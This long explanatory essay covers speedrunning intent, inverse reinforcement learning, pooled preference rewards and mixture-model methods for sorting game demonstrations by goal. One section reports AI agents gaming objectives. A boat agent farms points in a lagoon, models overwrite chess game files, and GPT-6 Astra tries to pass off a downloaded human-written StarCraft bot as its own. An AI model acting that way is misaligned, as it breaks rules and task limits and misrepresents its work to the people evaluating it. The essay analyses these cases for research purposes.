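Developers sometimes say why they left a bug in. In Den of Geek's *Chris Pratt Got Confirmation About a Long-Rumored Super Mario Glitch*, the actor Charlie Day recalls Shigeru Miyamoto, the game's designer, telling him that the team had found some glitches and kept them for people to discover, but had missed one or two others. This second-hand anecdote suggests that even a complete list of the bugs in the first release would include both accidents and glitches the team chose to keep. According to GamesRadar+'s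 *One of Mario's iconic abilities was actually just a glitch*, Miyamoto thought one glitch was fun and left it in, and it later became one of Mario's standard moves.

So whether a technique is intended may change over time. Nobody planned the move when they wrote the code, but Miyamoto accepted it before the game came out, and later designers built on it. Someone who wants to infer *the* designer's intent has to say which of these moments they mean.

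Other developers wanted speed from the start. John Romero's *Wolfenstein 3D* (1992) displayed a "par time" for each level, which he based on his own best times and meant players to try to beat. *Doom* kept the par times and let people record and share their play. A fast run through either game is good evidence of one thing the designer wanted. Even the *Prince of Persia* speedruns are partly in the spirit of the game, which has a time limit, though its designers almost certainly didn't intend players to rescue the princess by quitting.

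### Who decides what is cheating?

Speedrunners argue a good deal about cheating, mostly over what makes a contest fair. Twin Galaxies, an early record-keeper, prohibited glitches and unintended mechanics. Another site, Speed Demos Archive, accepted them, so a run that Twin Galaxies would disqualify for a wrong warp could still earn a record there.

Equipment causes disputes too. From October 2025, the rules for *Super Mario Bros.* allowed runners to switch between a keyboard and a controller during a run. In February 2026 moderators considered a ban, and a majority voted for it. Niftski, who used the technique, publicly accused a rival of rigging the vote. The community reversed the ban in July after more feedback from players. A run from this period could have been valid, then invalid, then valid again, even though what the player did and wanted had not changed.

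Joining pieces of several recordings and presenting them as one continuous run is cheating by everyone's standards, because it deceives the other players about what happened. In Suits's terms, such a person is a cheat, while somebody who uses a wrong warp in any% follows every rule of the contest they entered. Arbitrary code execution is harder to judge. Players of some other games already use it to jump straight to the closing credits, and Smith asks whether it belongs in "real" runs at all. A runner who writes new instructions into the console's memory is arguably playing their own game rather than Nintendo's. But both this and the wrong warp are done using only the buttons, and it is difficult to find a principle that separates them cleanly.

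A speedrunning community's rulings on which techniques to allow are evidence about the community's own contest. They are weaker evidence about the designer's intent, because the designer may have liked a technique the community banned or disliked one it accepted.

### When software agents try to speedrun

Fujinuma and colleagues turned speedrunning into a test for AI agents, in this case large language models that can act in a game through software. Their test, SpeedrunBench, has nine games, and in many of them the goal is to complete only part of the game, such as reaching the end of the first level or earning the first badge.

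- *Super Mario Bros.*, *Super Mario Land* and *SuperTux* are platform games.
- *Mario Kart 64* and *SuperTuxKart* are racing games.
- *Pokémon Blue/Red* and *Tuxemon* are role-playing games.
- *Civilization I* is a strategy game, and *Astray* is a maze puzzle.

Several of the less famous games are open-source counterparts of the Nintendo ones. The researchers included them because the models' training data probably contains far less about how to play them quickly.

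In the online setting, an agent sees the screen and chooses its next action or short series of actions while the game runs. The three models that earned the first badge in *Pokémon* were all far slower than the human record of about 40,000 frames. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. A test that measured only completion would have given all three the same score.

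The offline settings are closer to making a tool-assisted run. The agent writes the inputs for an entire run, the software replays them and reports how many frames they took or how far they got, and the agent edits the list. It usually has 200 turns. It starts from scratch in one version and from a working but slow example in the other. No agent matched a human record within the turn limit. The from-scratch runs of *SuperTux* came closest, at 118% of the record time, while the *Pokémon* runs took nearly four times the record time.

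The slow example turned out to be a handicap. In *SuperTux* it came from an online run by GPT-5.6 Sol and lasted 9,498 frames.

| Model | Frames, starting from scratch | Frames, starting from the slow example | Frames, slow example plus extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |

When given the example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved on it by less than 1%, but it found a route almost five times as fast when it started without one. The pattern was the same in *Super Mario Land*, where the example came from a human player. The best agent given that run cut it from 6,017 frames to 5,145, while the best run from scratch took 2,835. GLM 5.2, a weaker model, was an exception in *SuperTux*, where it reached the goal only when given the example.

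The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers let each agent test up to 200 candidate runs per turn before submitting one. All the models they tried this way escaped the slow route, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record.

The agents were told to minimise frames, so the example can't have misled them about the goal. A shortage of tests can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that started from scratch also got one result per turn. Starting from a working run probably encouraged small repairs, since one bad edit can ruin everything after it, and easy testing probably made bigger changes less risky. Whatever the cause, a demonstration by a player who only wanted to finish can hold back a learner meant to be fast, even when the learner has been given the right objective in writing.

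A good example does much less harm. Starting from a tool-assisted *Super Mario Bros.* run of 18,834 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol found a run three frames faster. The tests did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

### Agents that win the wrong way

Speedrunners choose to ignore the score, whereas software agents have produced some of the best-known exploits by following it too closely. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent they had trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the point is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

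A log of the boat's behaviour would be excellent evidence of the reward OpenAI used in training, but misleading evidence of what the game's designers wanted. The agent stayed within the game. When Palisade Research asked AI models to beat a strong chess program, some overwrote the game's files, Fortune (2025) reported.

A case from October 2026 had even less to do with the rules of the game itself. In the StarSkirmish contest, each language model has an hour to write a program, or bot, that plays the strategy game *StarCraft*. In September, its creator, McPheeters (2026), described it in *StarSkirmish Bench* as a test of how strong a bot a model can write. Kicevski (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* that GPT-6 Astra was doing badly on 2 October when it downloaded Stardust, a top-rated bot by a human programmer, and tried to use that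 in place of its own. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

If winning had been the only goal, the substitution would have been an excellent move. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports that in a later round of tests, Astra's own bots won just 7% of their games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots. But the organiser's description of the task and his response to the copy made his intent clear. Stardust's programmer, bmnielsen, had also stated his wishes in the licence for *Stardust*. It forbids anyone to enter a modified copy in a *StarCraft* AI competition without his written consent, because people had entered many barely altered copies of his previous bot in tournaments in 2018.

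## What happens when one reward is fitted to everyone?

An observer can tell what a speedrunner wanted from the category of the run. Most recordings of play have no such label, and researchers usually pool them and fit a single reward function. For maximum-entropy IRL, we can work out exactly what reward this produces, because the recordings affect it only through a few averages.

### Matching the averages

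Write f(τ) for the counts that describe a run τ and θ for the weights on them, so that the run's reward is θ · f(τ) and its probability is exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ). (The weights can absorb β, so it drops out.) The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded runs. Per run, it comes to

L(θ) = θ · f̄ − ln Z(θ)

where f̄ is the list of average counts in the recordings. The individual runs have disappeared from the formula. Two sets of recordings with the same averages therefore lead to the same reward, however differently the people in them played.

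To find the best weights, we differentiate L with respect to each one. The first term gives the recorded average of that weight's count. The second gives the sum of f(τ) × exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ) over all possible runs, which is the model's predicted average. The slope is the recorded average minus the predicted average, so it is zero only when the two are equal, a condition called feature matching. Ziebart and colleagues note that, in games without randomness, simple hill-climbing on L finds the best fit. Gleave and Toyer derive the same slope for games with randomness and extend it to neural-network rewards, which lose the original maximum-entropy justification but seem to work in practice.

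Ziebart and colleagues take a guarantee for feature matching from Abbeel and Ng. If the demonstrator's true reward is a weighted sum of the feature counts, a learner that matches the average counts will earn the same reward on average, whatever the weights are. The guarantee is weaker with many demonstrators, because the learner only does as well by each person's reward as the whole group did on average, which may be much worse than that person did alone.

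### Three routes to the exit

Suppose a level has three routes, and all of them end at the exit with the hero alive.

| Route | Steps | Treasures | Recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 6 | 50 |

Half the players are runners who want the fastest exit, and half are collectors who want all the treasure. Across both groups, runs average 25 steps and three treasures, the same as route B.

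Suppose each treasure adds w to the reward and each step subtracts c. Route B then has a reward 3w − 15c higher than A's, and C's is higher than B's by the same amount. The model's probabilities for A, B and C are in the ratio 1 : x : x², where x = exp(3w − 15c). The predicted average is three treasures only when x = 1, which requires w = 5c. So under the best single reward, a treasure is worth five steps and the three routes are equally good. The model therefore predicts that a third of the players will take B, but none of them do.

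More data won't help, since a million runs with the same split have the same averages. Changing the weights won't help either. B's probability is always the geometric mean of the other two, so no weighted sum of steps and treasures can make both extremes popular and the middle unpopular.

The fit doesn't even show that anyone cares about treasure, because any value of c works as long as w is five times as large, including zero for both. The two groups have strong, opposite wishes, but together they produce the same averages as a group with no wishes.

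The log-likelihood does register the poor fit. Each recorded run has a probability of one third, so the log-likelihood per run is ln(1/3), or about −1.10. Now suppose the model has two rewards in equal shares, one with a steep cost for steps and one with a high value for treasure. As these become sharper, the probability of each recorded run approaches one half and the log-likelihood approaches ln(1/2), or about −0.69. Over 100 runs, that makes the recordings about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as probable. (Fitting two rewards takes a different algorithm, because it must also work out which runs belong to which reward.)

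Things change if one group outnumbers the other.

| Runs on A and C | Predicted share of A | Predicted share of B | Predicted share of C | Log-likelihood, one reward | Log-likelihood limit, two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 33% | 33% | 33% | −1.10 | −0.69 |
| 40 and 60 | 24% | 32% | 44% | −1.07 | −0.67 |
| 20 and 80 | 8% | 24% | 68% | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 10 and 90 | 3% | 15% | 83% | −0.54 | −0.33 |

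With the step penalty set at 0.1, the fitted value of a treasure rises from 5 steps when players are evenly split to about 6 with 60 collectors and 8.5 with 80, even though no player's preferences have changed. The fitted value mostly reflects the number of collectors, but it could be mistaken for a measure of how much players like treasure.

The predicted shares move gradually with the number of collectors, but the best route under the fitted reward changes abruptly. With 51 collectors in a hundred players, the model still predicts a nearly even three-way split, but an artificial player that maximises the fitted reward will take C every time. With 49 collectors, it will take A every time.

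### When the average is good enough

A pooled reward does little harm if people want nearly the same thing. Suppose the penalty per step is still 0.1, and half the players value a treasure at 4.5 steps and the other half at 5.5. If they choose according to the maximum-entropy model, 33.1% of them will take route B. A single reward predicts 33.3%, which is too close to notice the difference. This may partly explain why pooling worked reasonably well for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

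Fitting one reward to everyone is also harmless if the aim is to predict totals. The pooled reward correctly predicts that 100 runners and collectors will open 300 treasures between them. It is worse at predicting how many each player opens, since it predicts that about 33 players will finish with exactly three and none do.

The pooled reward becomes a problem when someone uses it to choose actions. An artificial companion that maximises it while playing on a person's behalf has no reason to prefer any other route to B, which wastes 15 steps for a runner and leaves half the treasure behind for a collector. A compromise could be right if the whole group had to share one route, but here each player could have had their own.

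The pooled reward can also mispredict play on new levels. Suppose the exit is 10 steps away and a detour leads to three treasures. The pooled reward values each treasure at five steps, so it predicts that most players will take the detour if it adds 12 steps and skip it if it adds 18. How large those majorities are depends on c, which the first level left open. If runners never take detours and collectors always do, the players will actually split evenly in both cases.

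A reward more flexible than the simple one in the example could fit the recordings but still misdescribe the players. A neural network could assign equally high values to A and C and a far lower value to B. That would fit the recordings as well as the two sharp rewards do, with a log-likelihood approaching ln(1/2). But it describes 100 people who all dislike B and choose between A and C with equal probability, which is true of none of them. One run per person can't distinguish this explanation from the correct one. Two runs can, because people choosing at random would repeat their first route only half the time, while runners and collectors would repeat it every time.

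### Difficulties of scale on Atari

Early attempts to apply IRL to Atari games did badly for a different reason. Tucker and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no IRL algorithm had reached human-level performance on these games, although programs trained directly on the score beat humans on 70% of them. They started with adversarial IRL, in which one network learns to tell the expert's moves from a learner's, and its judgments serve as the learner's reward. The basic version never did better than random play on Atari.

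Tucker and colleagues blamed both the games and the judging network. An Atari screen, after standard processing, takes 28,224 numbers to describe, compared with 376 for a difficult simulated robot. Rewards are also abrupt, since a shot that misses its target by one pixel earns none of the points for a hit. The judging network tended to memorise the few recordings it had, so it was bad at recognising new runs by the same expert.

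They responded by training the judge on more of the learner's past moves, keeping the scale of the reward steady, and testing a compressed description of the screen. These changes were enough for Catcher but not for Enduro, where the learner worked out how to accelerate and stay on the road but did not learn to avoid other cars.

Mixed goals can't explain the shortfall, because a single artificial expert supplied all the demonstrations for each game.

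The paper describes something similar to route B. An expert may dodge an obstacle by swerving left or right. A naive learner that gives both directions similar rewards may not swerve far enough either way and may crash. But a single reward is adequate here, because left and right are equally good for the same player and going straight is bad. The network only has to represent a sharp boundary. A better network could also rule out route B, but it still wouldn't show that half the players want A and half want C.

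Methods have clearly improved on scale since 2018, although *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) still calls it challenging to apply maximum-entropy IRL to complex problems with many dimensions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learned from raw pixels with 20 demonstrations per game. It averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 19.1 and 597 for behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring a goal. The demonstrations again came from an expert trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the demonstrators disagree.

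### Comparisons from people with different aims

Researchers can also ask people which of two things they prefer and fit a reward to the answers. Developers of chatbots do this routinely, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard Bradley–Terry model says that a person prefers a to b with probability

exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

where u is the reward. This is the exponential rule from maximum-entropy IRL with only two options.

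*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when the answers depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's judgments but that the learning algorithm doesn't receive, such as who is answering. It proves that the fitted reward ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option.

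The proof has the same form as feature matching. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version for the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every option. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate must equal its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the real win rates. The paper traces the equality between predicted and real win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

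We can run the same vote on the three routes. Runners prefer A to B to C, and collectors have the reverse order. With 50 of each, every route wins half its comparisons, so the fitted reward scores them equally, as before. We then add a fourth route that collects all six treasures in 41 steps. Both groups think it slightly worse than C, so C wins every comparison with it and C's average win rate rises to 67%, while A and B stay at 50%. The fitted reward now puts C first, although nobody's opinion of the original three routes has changed. Halpern and colleagues report a general proof that near-duplicates can shift a reward of this kind.

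Borda count can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60 players are runners, and the other 40 like three treasures best, then six, then none. Most players prefer A to either alternative, but B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the fitted reward favours B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that preference learning inherits from Borda count. Whether it is a failure depends on the purpose. Halpern and colleagues point out that the rule tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, and a group that must share a single choice may prefer such a rule.

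The rule can't take into account how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps the majority a little and hurts the poorer students a lot. Mentioning the grant has the higher average benefit but the lower Borda count. The researchers also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using people's response times as extra evidence.

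The fitted reward generally does rank the options by average benefit if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every option. The players who value treasure at 4.5 and 5.5 steps are a little like this. The runners and collectors don't fit this case, because who is choosing matters a great deal for A and C and much less for B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on real data from people comparing pairs of chatbot answers. In half the comparisons, people chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. They fitted one reward to each half and a third to the pooled data. They then measured how often each reward scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

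| Comparisons used | Harmful answer favoured | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled reward falls between the other two on both measures. It is much safer than the helpfulness reward, but still favours the harmful answer a quarter of the time. A developer who wanted a chatbot to be helpful except when that would be harmful didn't get that by pooling the two sets of answers.

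The researchers propose learning a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single number. The share of the variation explained by the answers fell from 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves to 0.53 on the pooled data, so the method detected that something was missing without using the labels. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version, with no loss of agreement on helpfulness. But a wide range only shows that people disagree about an option, not which people want what.

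### What pooling preserves

A pooled reward can still capture preferences that everyone shares. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) models users who have different goals but share a strong dislike of unsafe behaviour. It proves that, if the shared penalty is large enough and the data are unlimited, a single reward will rank every safe run above every unsafe one. By the same reasoning, comparisons from runners and collectors who all hate dying should produce a reward that penalises death, however it scores treasure. The argument would not hold if the data included NetHack players who collect deaths.

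On everything else, the largest group can determine the ranking by itself. Lin and Brown derived a share of the data above which the fitted reward ranks all runs exactly as that group does. For three routes the formula gives two-thirds, which is why the 60 runners lost to the supporters of B and 67 would have won.

The researchers also ran simulations in which one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. In one simulation, the majority wanted a robot to stand still and the rest wanted it to move fast, while everyone wanted it to avoid certain areas. The learned reward favoured safe runs but overvalued standing still. When they combined such rewards with rewards for new tasks, the imbalance reduced average performance by at least 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the performance of a method that knows the true safety rule. A method that learned a separate skill for each inferred preference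 lost less than 0.02.

*AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, also avoids a single reward, because pooling judgments from many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. It uses several sets of weights and chooses among them using recorded information about the context. Choosing this way isn't possible for anonymous players whose recordings contain only their moves.

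Repeated observations of the same person are the more promising evidence for games. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposite preferences. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The 38 MiniDungeons players each completed ten levels, so their recordings contain this kind of evidence as long as they still identify who played each run.

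## How can demonstrations be sorted by goal?

Multi-intention IRL is given neither the players' goals nor a sorted set of recordings, so it starts from a guess at the goals and then alternates between two steps. It assigns each recording to the goal that makes it most probable, then re-estimates each goal by running ordinary IRL on the recordings assigned to it.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, developed the standard way to sort demonstrations by goal. The researcher has to supply K, the number of intentions, which is hard to choose. The method also assumes that whoever made a recording kept the same goal throughout.

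### The mixture and how to fit it

A mixture model treats each recording as the work of one of K hidden sources. Here a source is an intention, with its own reward weights θₖ and a share ρₖ (rho) of the data. The shares add up to one. The probability of a run τ is then

P(τ) = ρ₁ P(τ | θ₁) + ρ₂ P(τ | θ₂) + … + ρ_K P(τ | θ_K)

Each P(τ | θₖ) can come from any single-reward model. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used the exponential rule, with β set to 0.5, to find the probability of each action in a run, then multiplied these probabilities. The whole-run maximum-entropy formula also works.

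The log-likelihood of the data is the sum of ln P(τ) over all the recorded runs. It is awkward to maximise directly because each logarithm contains a sum over all K rewards, so changing one reward changes which runs the others need to explain. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a general statistical method for data with missing labels, gets around this in a loop:

1. Guess the K rewards and their shares.
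2. For each run i and each reward k, compute the *responsibility*, uᵢₖ = ρₖ P(τᵢ | θₖ) / P(τᵢ). This is the probability, under the current guess, that intention k produced run i.
3. Refit each reward to all the runs, counting run i with weight uᵢₖ. In symbols, choose θₖ to maximise the sum of uᵢₖ × ln P(τᵢ | θₖ).
4. Set each share ρₖ to the average of its responsibilities.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the numbers barely change.

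Step 3 is ordinary IRL with weighted data. With a maximum-entropy model, this is again feature matching, except that each reward has to match the weighted average feature counts of the runs attributed to it instead of the average over all players.

The loop never makes the fit worse. For any positive weights uₖ that add up to one, the shape of the logarithm guarantees that

ln P(τ) ≥ the sum over k of uₖ × ln(ρₖ P(τ | θₖ) / uₖ)

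and the two sides are equal when the weights are the responsibilities. Step 2 therefore makes the sides equal. Steps 3 and 4 make the right-hand side as large as possible, and the left-hand side has to rise at least as much. This guarantees progress, but not that the loop ends at the best answer.

### One round on the three routes

We can run the loop by hand on the level with three routes, where 50 players took A (10 steps, no treasure), 50 took C (40 steps, six treasures) and nobody took the intermediate route B. We set the rewards for A, B and C to 0, d and 2d. The slope d combines the value of three more treasures with the penalty for 15 more steps, so it is negative for a runner and positive for a collector.

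Suppose we guess slopes of −1 and +1 with equal shares. The first reward gives route A a probability of 0.665, and the second gives it 0.090. The first reward's responsibility for an A run is therefore 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.090), or 0.88. By symmetry, its responsibility for a C run is 0.12.

To refit the first reward, we count each A run as 0.88 of a run and each C run as 0.12. This gives about 44 A runs and 6 C runs, with an average of 0.72 treasures. We then set the slope to −1.56, where the model also predicts an average of 0.72. Refitting the second reward in the same way gives a slope of +1.56, and the shares stay equal. With the new slopes, the first reward's responsibility for an A run rises from 0.88 to 0.96.

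| Refits | Slopes | Responsibility of the first reward for an A run | Predicted share of B | Log-likelihood per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and +1 | 0.88 | 24% | −0.97 |
| 1 | −1.56 and +1.56 | 0.96 | 17% | −0.88 |
| 2 | −2.53 and +2.53 | 0.994 | 7% | −0.77 |
| 3 | −4.39 and +4.39 | 0.9998 | 1% | −0.71 |

The single pooled reward predicts that a third of players will take B. The mixture corrects this within a few rounds, and its log-likelihood approaches −0.69, the limit for two rewards.

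The slopes never converge, because a steeper slope always makes the recorded runs slightly more probable, and each slope nearly doubles in size with every further round. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty for large weights. If we subtract half the square of each slope from the total log-likelihood of the 100 runs, the slopes converge to about −2.8 and +2.8. A different penalty would give different values, so the size of the slopes is weak evidence of how much anyone wants treasure.

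If one more player took route B, the first reward's responsibility for that run would be 0.5 in every round, because the two rewards always make B equally probable. That is reasonable if everyone is either a runner or a collector, but wrong for someone who likes B best. This mixture can't represent that person however many rewards we add, because no slope makes B the favourite route.

### Puddles and a highway

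Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried EM on a grid of 25 squares with a goal and some puddles. They imagined two experts, one who always walked around the puddles and one who ignored them. The first supplied five unlabeled runs and the second supplied seven. With K set to 5, ten rounds of EM produced two distinct policies and three copies.

The algorithm assigned the clear runs correctly. It gave one run by the expert who ignored puddles a 0.3 probability of coming from the expert who avoided them. Some uncertainty is reasonable, since a person who doesn't care about puddles will sometimes miss them by luck. Such luck can also lead to an overly strong inference. In another example, the researchers gave their single-reward algorithm one path that reached the goal without touching a puddle. The path was one of many equally short ones, but the algorithm inferred a dislike of puddles because that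 dislike makes the observed path more probable than indifference does.

Their other test used a simulated highway with three lanes and room to drive off the road on either side. A person steered the car in four styles:

- "Safe" avoided both collisions and leaving the road.
- "Student" avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road.
- "Demolition" hit every car and stayed on the road.
- "Nasty" hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road.

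The researchers ran EM on the unlabelled driving with K set to 6, then showed the program a new stretch of Student driving and scored the program's own driving by Student's reward. It did much better than a learner that pooled all the recordings. It also beat one that used only the new stretch, so the old recordings were useful once EM had sorted them. However, this was an easy case because one person acted out four exaggerated driving styles, and a driver who tries to hit every car is easy to tell from one who tries to miss them.

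To choose its actions, the program calculated the probability of each goal given the new driving, averaged the recovered rewards weighted by those probabilities, and maximised the average. This is the right way to maximise expected reward if all the rewards are on the same scale, but EM doesn't ensure that they are. Suppose the program assigns a 90% probability to someone being a runner with a slope of −1, and 10% to their being a collector with a slope of +10. The average slope is +0.1, so the program goes for all the treasure, even though the collectors' steeper slope may mean only that they played more consistently.

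Researchers can replace the model in step 3 without changing the rest of the loop. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) used a newer learner that can handle 142 measurements of the current situation. The recordings came from 53 students using a program that teaches probability. Before each problem, they chose to solve it alone, solve it with the program, or see a worked solution. EM sorted the students into groups of 25, 13, 11 and 4. In cross-validation, the mixture predicted 79.5% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 73.7% for the same learner with a single group.

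Islam takes the improvement as a sign that the students had different reward functions. This is some evidence for that, but a model with four groups is more flexible than a model with one, so it could also predict better if the students had the same goal and different habits. The learner fits each group's policy directly, without first producing a reward function that somebody could inspect. On hospital records of patients at risk of septic shock, the mixture did better than the single-group version on every measure in one dataset, but the results were mixed in two others, which Islam attributes to those datasets being much smaller.

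### Getting stuck, and losing small groups

EM can stop at a poor answer because it accepts only changes that improve the fit. In the three-route level, if both slopes start at zero, every responsibility is 0.5, so step 3 fits both rewards to identical data. Both slopes then stay at zero, and each reward is just the pooled reward. A small difference between the starting slopes prevents this. Slopes of −0.1 and +0.1 move to about −0.15 and +0.15 in one round and keep moving apart. With more groups, EM may get stuck permanently. For example, two rewards might split the runners between them, leaving a third to fit everyone else.

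Most of the theory about this concerns Gaussian mixtures, in which each source produces a bell-shaped cloud of points. *Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality* (2019) proves that randomly started EM reaches a nearly optimal answer when there are two clouds. For three or more, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proved in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* that there can be bad solutions where EM stops, even when the clouds are equally large and well separated and the data are unlimited. They also proved that the chance of a random start ending at a bad solution approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of clouds grows.

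Recordings of behaviour, which don't follow Gaussian distributions, can be hard to sort even when there are only two groups. Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, sorted runs through a grid world that came from two sources. Randomly started EM averaged 73.2% accuracy, while clustering the runs first and then refining the clusters with EM averaged 96.6%. Their method models how runs move from state to state and doesn't infer rewards, but the sorting problem is much the same.

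A small group is at a disadvantage because step 2 multiplies by the shares. Suppose only 5 players in 100 are runners, and EM starts with the correct shares and slopes of −1 and +1. The runner reward's responsibility for an A run is then 0.28, so most of the credit for the runners' own route goes to the collectors. EM recovers here because A and C are so different, and the responsibility rises to 0.71 after one refit and 0.98 after two. But a run on route B is ambiguous, and it initially counts as 95% collector because 95% of players are collectors.

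Even with a better start, a mixture can miss very small groups. In the NetHack archive, about 600 of the 1.5 million human games ended with the "nudist" conduct intact. Suppose that a separate reward for those players would raise the log-likelihood of each of their games by 5, or 3,000 in total. If the same reward could instead capture a slight difference in style among half of all players, gaining 0.01 on each of 750,000 games, it would add 7,500. With K fixed, the best fit therefore splits the majority and does not give the nudists their own reward. A researcher looking for unusual goals may do better to search for them directly than to rely on a mixture.

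### Clustering before fitting

*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) replaces EM's random starting guess with a quick preliminary sort. It describes each run by its feature counts, such as steps and treasures, and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the runs into K groups with similar counts. The group sizes give the initial shares. For the initial rewards, it either fits ordinary IRL to each group or, more quickly, uses the group's average counts as its weights.

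After the counts are shifted so that the overall average is zero, the shortcut gives a group a positive weight on treasure if it collects more than average. On the three routes, the runners take 15 fewer steps than average and collect three fewer treasures, so they get a weight of -15 on steps and -3 on treasure. These weights correctly make A their favourite route, but they also wrongly imply that the runners dislike treasure. We can't correct this mistake using these recordings, because steps and treasure always rise together.

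Snoswell and colleagues proved that the shortcut gives a good start if the groups are far enough apart. They require that most of the runs a group could produce are *typical* of it. Typical runs must have similar counts, and there must be a gap between them and every other group's runs. If φ(τ) is the list of counts for a run, the condition on the gap is

φ(τ) · (φ(τₐ) − φ(τ_b)) ≥ m

for any typical runs τ and τₐ from one group, any run τ_b from outside it, and some positive margin m. Finally, k-means must get most runs right, so that a fraction δ of each cluster, less than half, is misplaced or untypical.

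Under these conditions, the first round of EM changes each run's responsibilities by at most

2δ + (1 − δ) × 2(K − 1) / (b + K − 1)

on average, where b grows very quickly with the margin m. The largest possible change is 2. With three groups, perfect clustering and b at 98, the limit is 0.04, and with 5% of each cluster misplaced it is about 0.14.

A small change means that EM has nearly converged. It doesn't guarantee that the rewards are correct, because EM can also converge to a wrong answer. The sorting is correct in this setting because the conditions assume that k-means sorts most of the demonstrations correctly.

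For their experiments, Snoswell and colleagues built a grid called ElementWorld, in which an agent crosses from bottom to top through lanes of different elements, such as water and grass. Each agent prefers one element, and receives a penalty of 1 for a square of that element and 10 for a square of any other. A tenth of moves went in a random direction. The researchers generated 100 worlds with three types of agent and 100 recorded runs each, and gave every method the value K = 3.

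| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Poorness of fit (negative log-likelihood) | Sorting error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, then IRL | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.7 |
| Clusters, then the shortcut | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.8 |
| True labels supplied | none | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.7 |

A sorting error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than chance. The reward error measures how much reward an agent would lose by acting on the recovered goals, using whichever pairing of recovered and true goals gives the lowest error.

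Starting from clusters worked about as well as having the true labels. Random starts fitted new runs almost as well but recovered noticeably worse rewards. This is more worrying because a common precaution with EM, starting it many times and keeping the best fit, may not help much if good and bad answers fit about equally well. However, the figures average over 100 different worlds, so the difference in fit could be clearer within any one world. The reward errors are also quite uncertain (6.8 ± 2.1 for random starts and 3.7 ± 1.1 for clusters followed by IRL).

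Snoswell and colleagues then added more random movement, which made the groups overlap and hurt every method, but starting from k-means generally remained the best option. It also coped with uneven group sizes, whereas starting from a Gaussian mixture was sensitive to them. This wasn't a severe test of whether small groups survive, because even in the most uneven setting each group was 60% as large as the one before, so with three groups the smallest still had about 18% of the runs.

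The separation conditions clearly failed for taxi drivers in Porto, Portugal. With GPS records and three groups, EM needed an average of 1.2 rounds when it started from clusters followed by IRL, compared with 3.3 from a random start, and the fits were about equally good. The shortcut took 4.2 rounds, which the researchers attribute to the overlap between groups. Some 85–90% of the drivers seemed to prefer roads with higher speed limits. A pooled reward would hide the drivers who preferred other kinds of road.

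### Goals that share most of their actions

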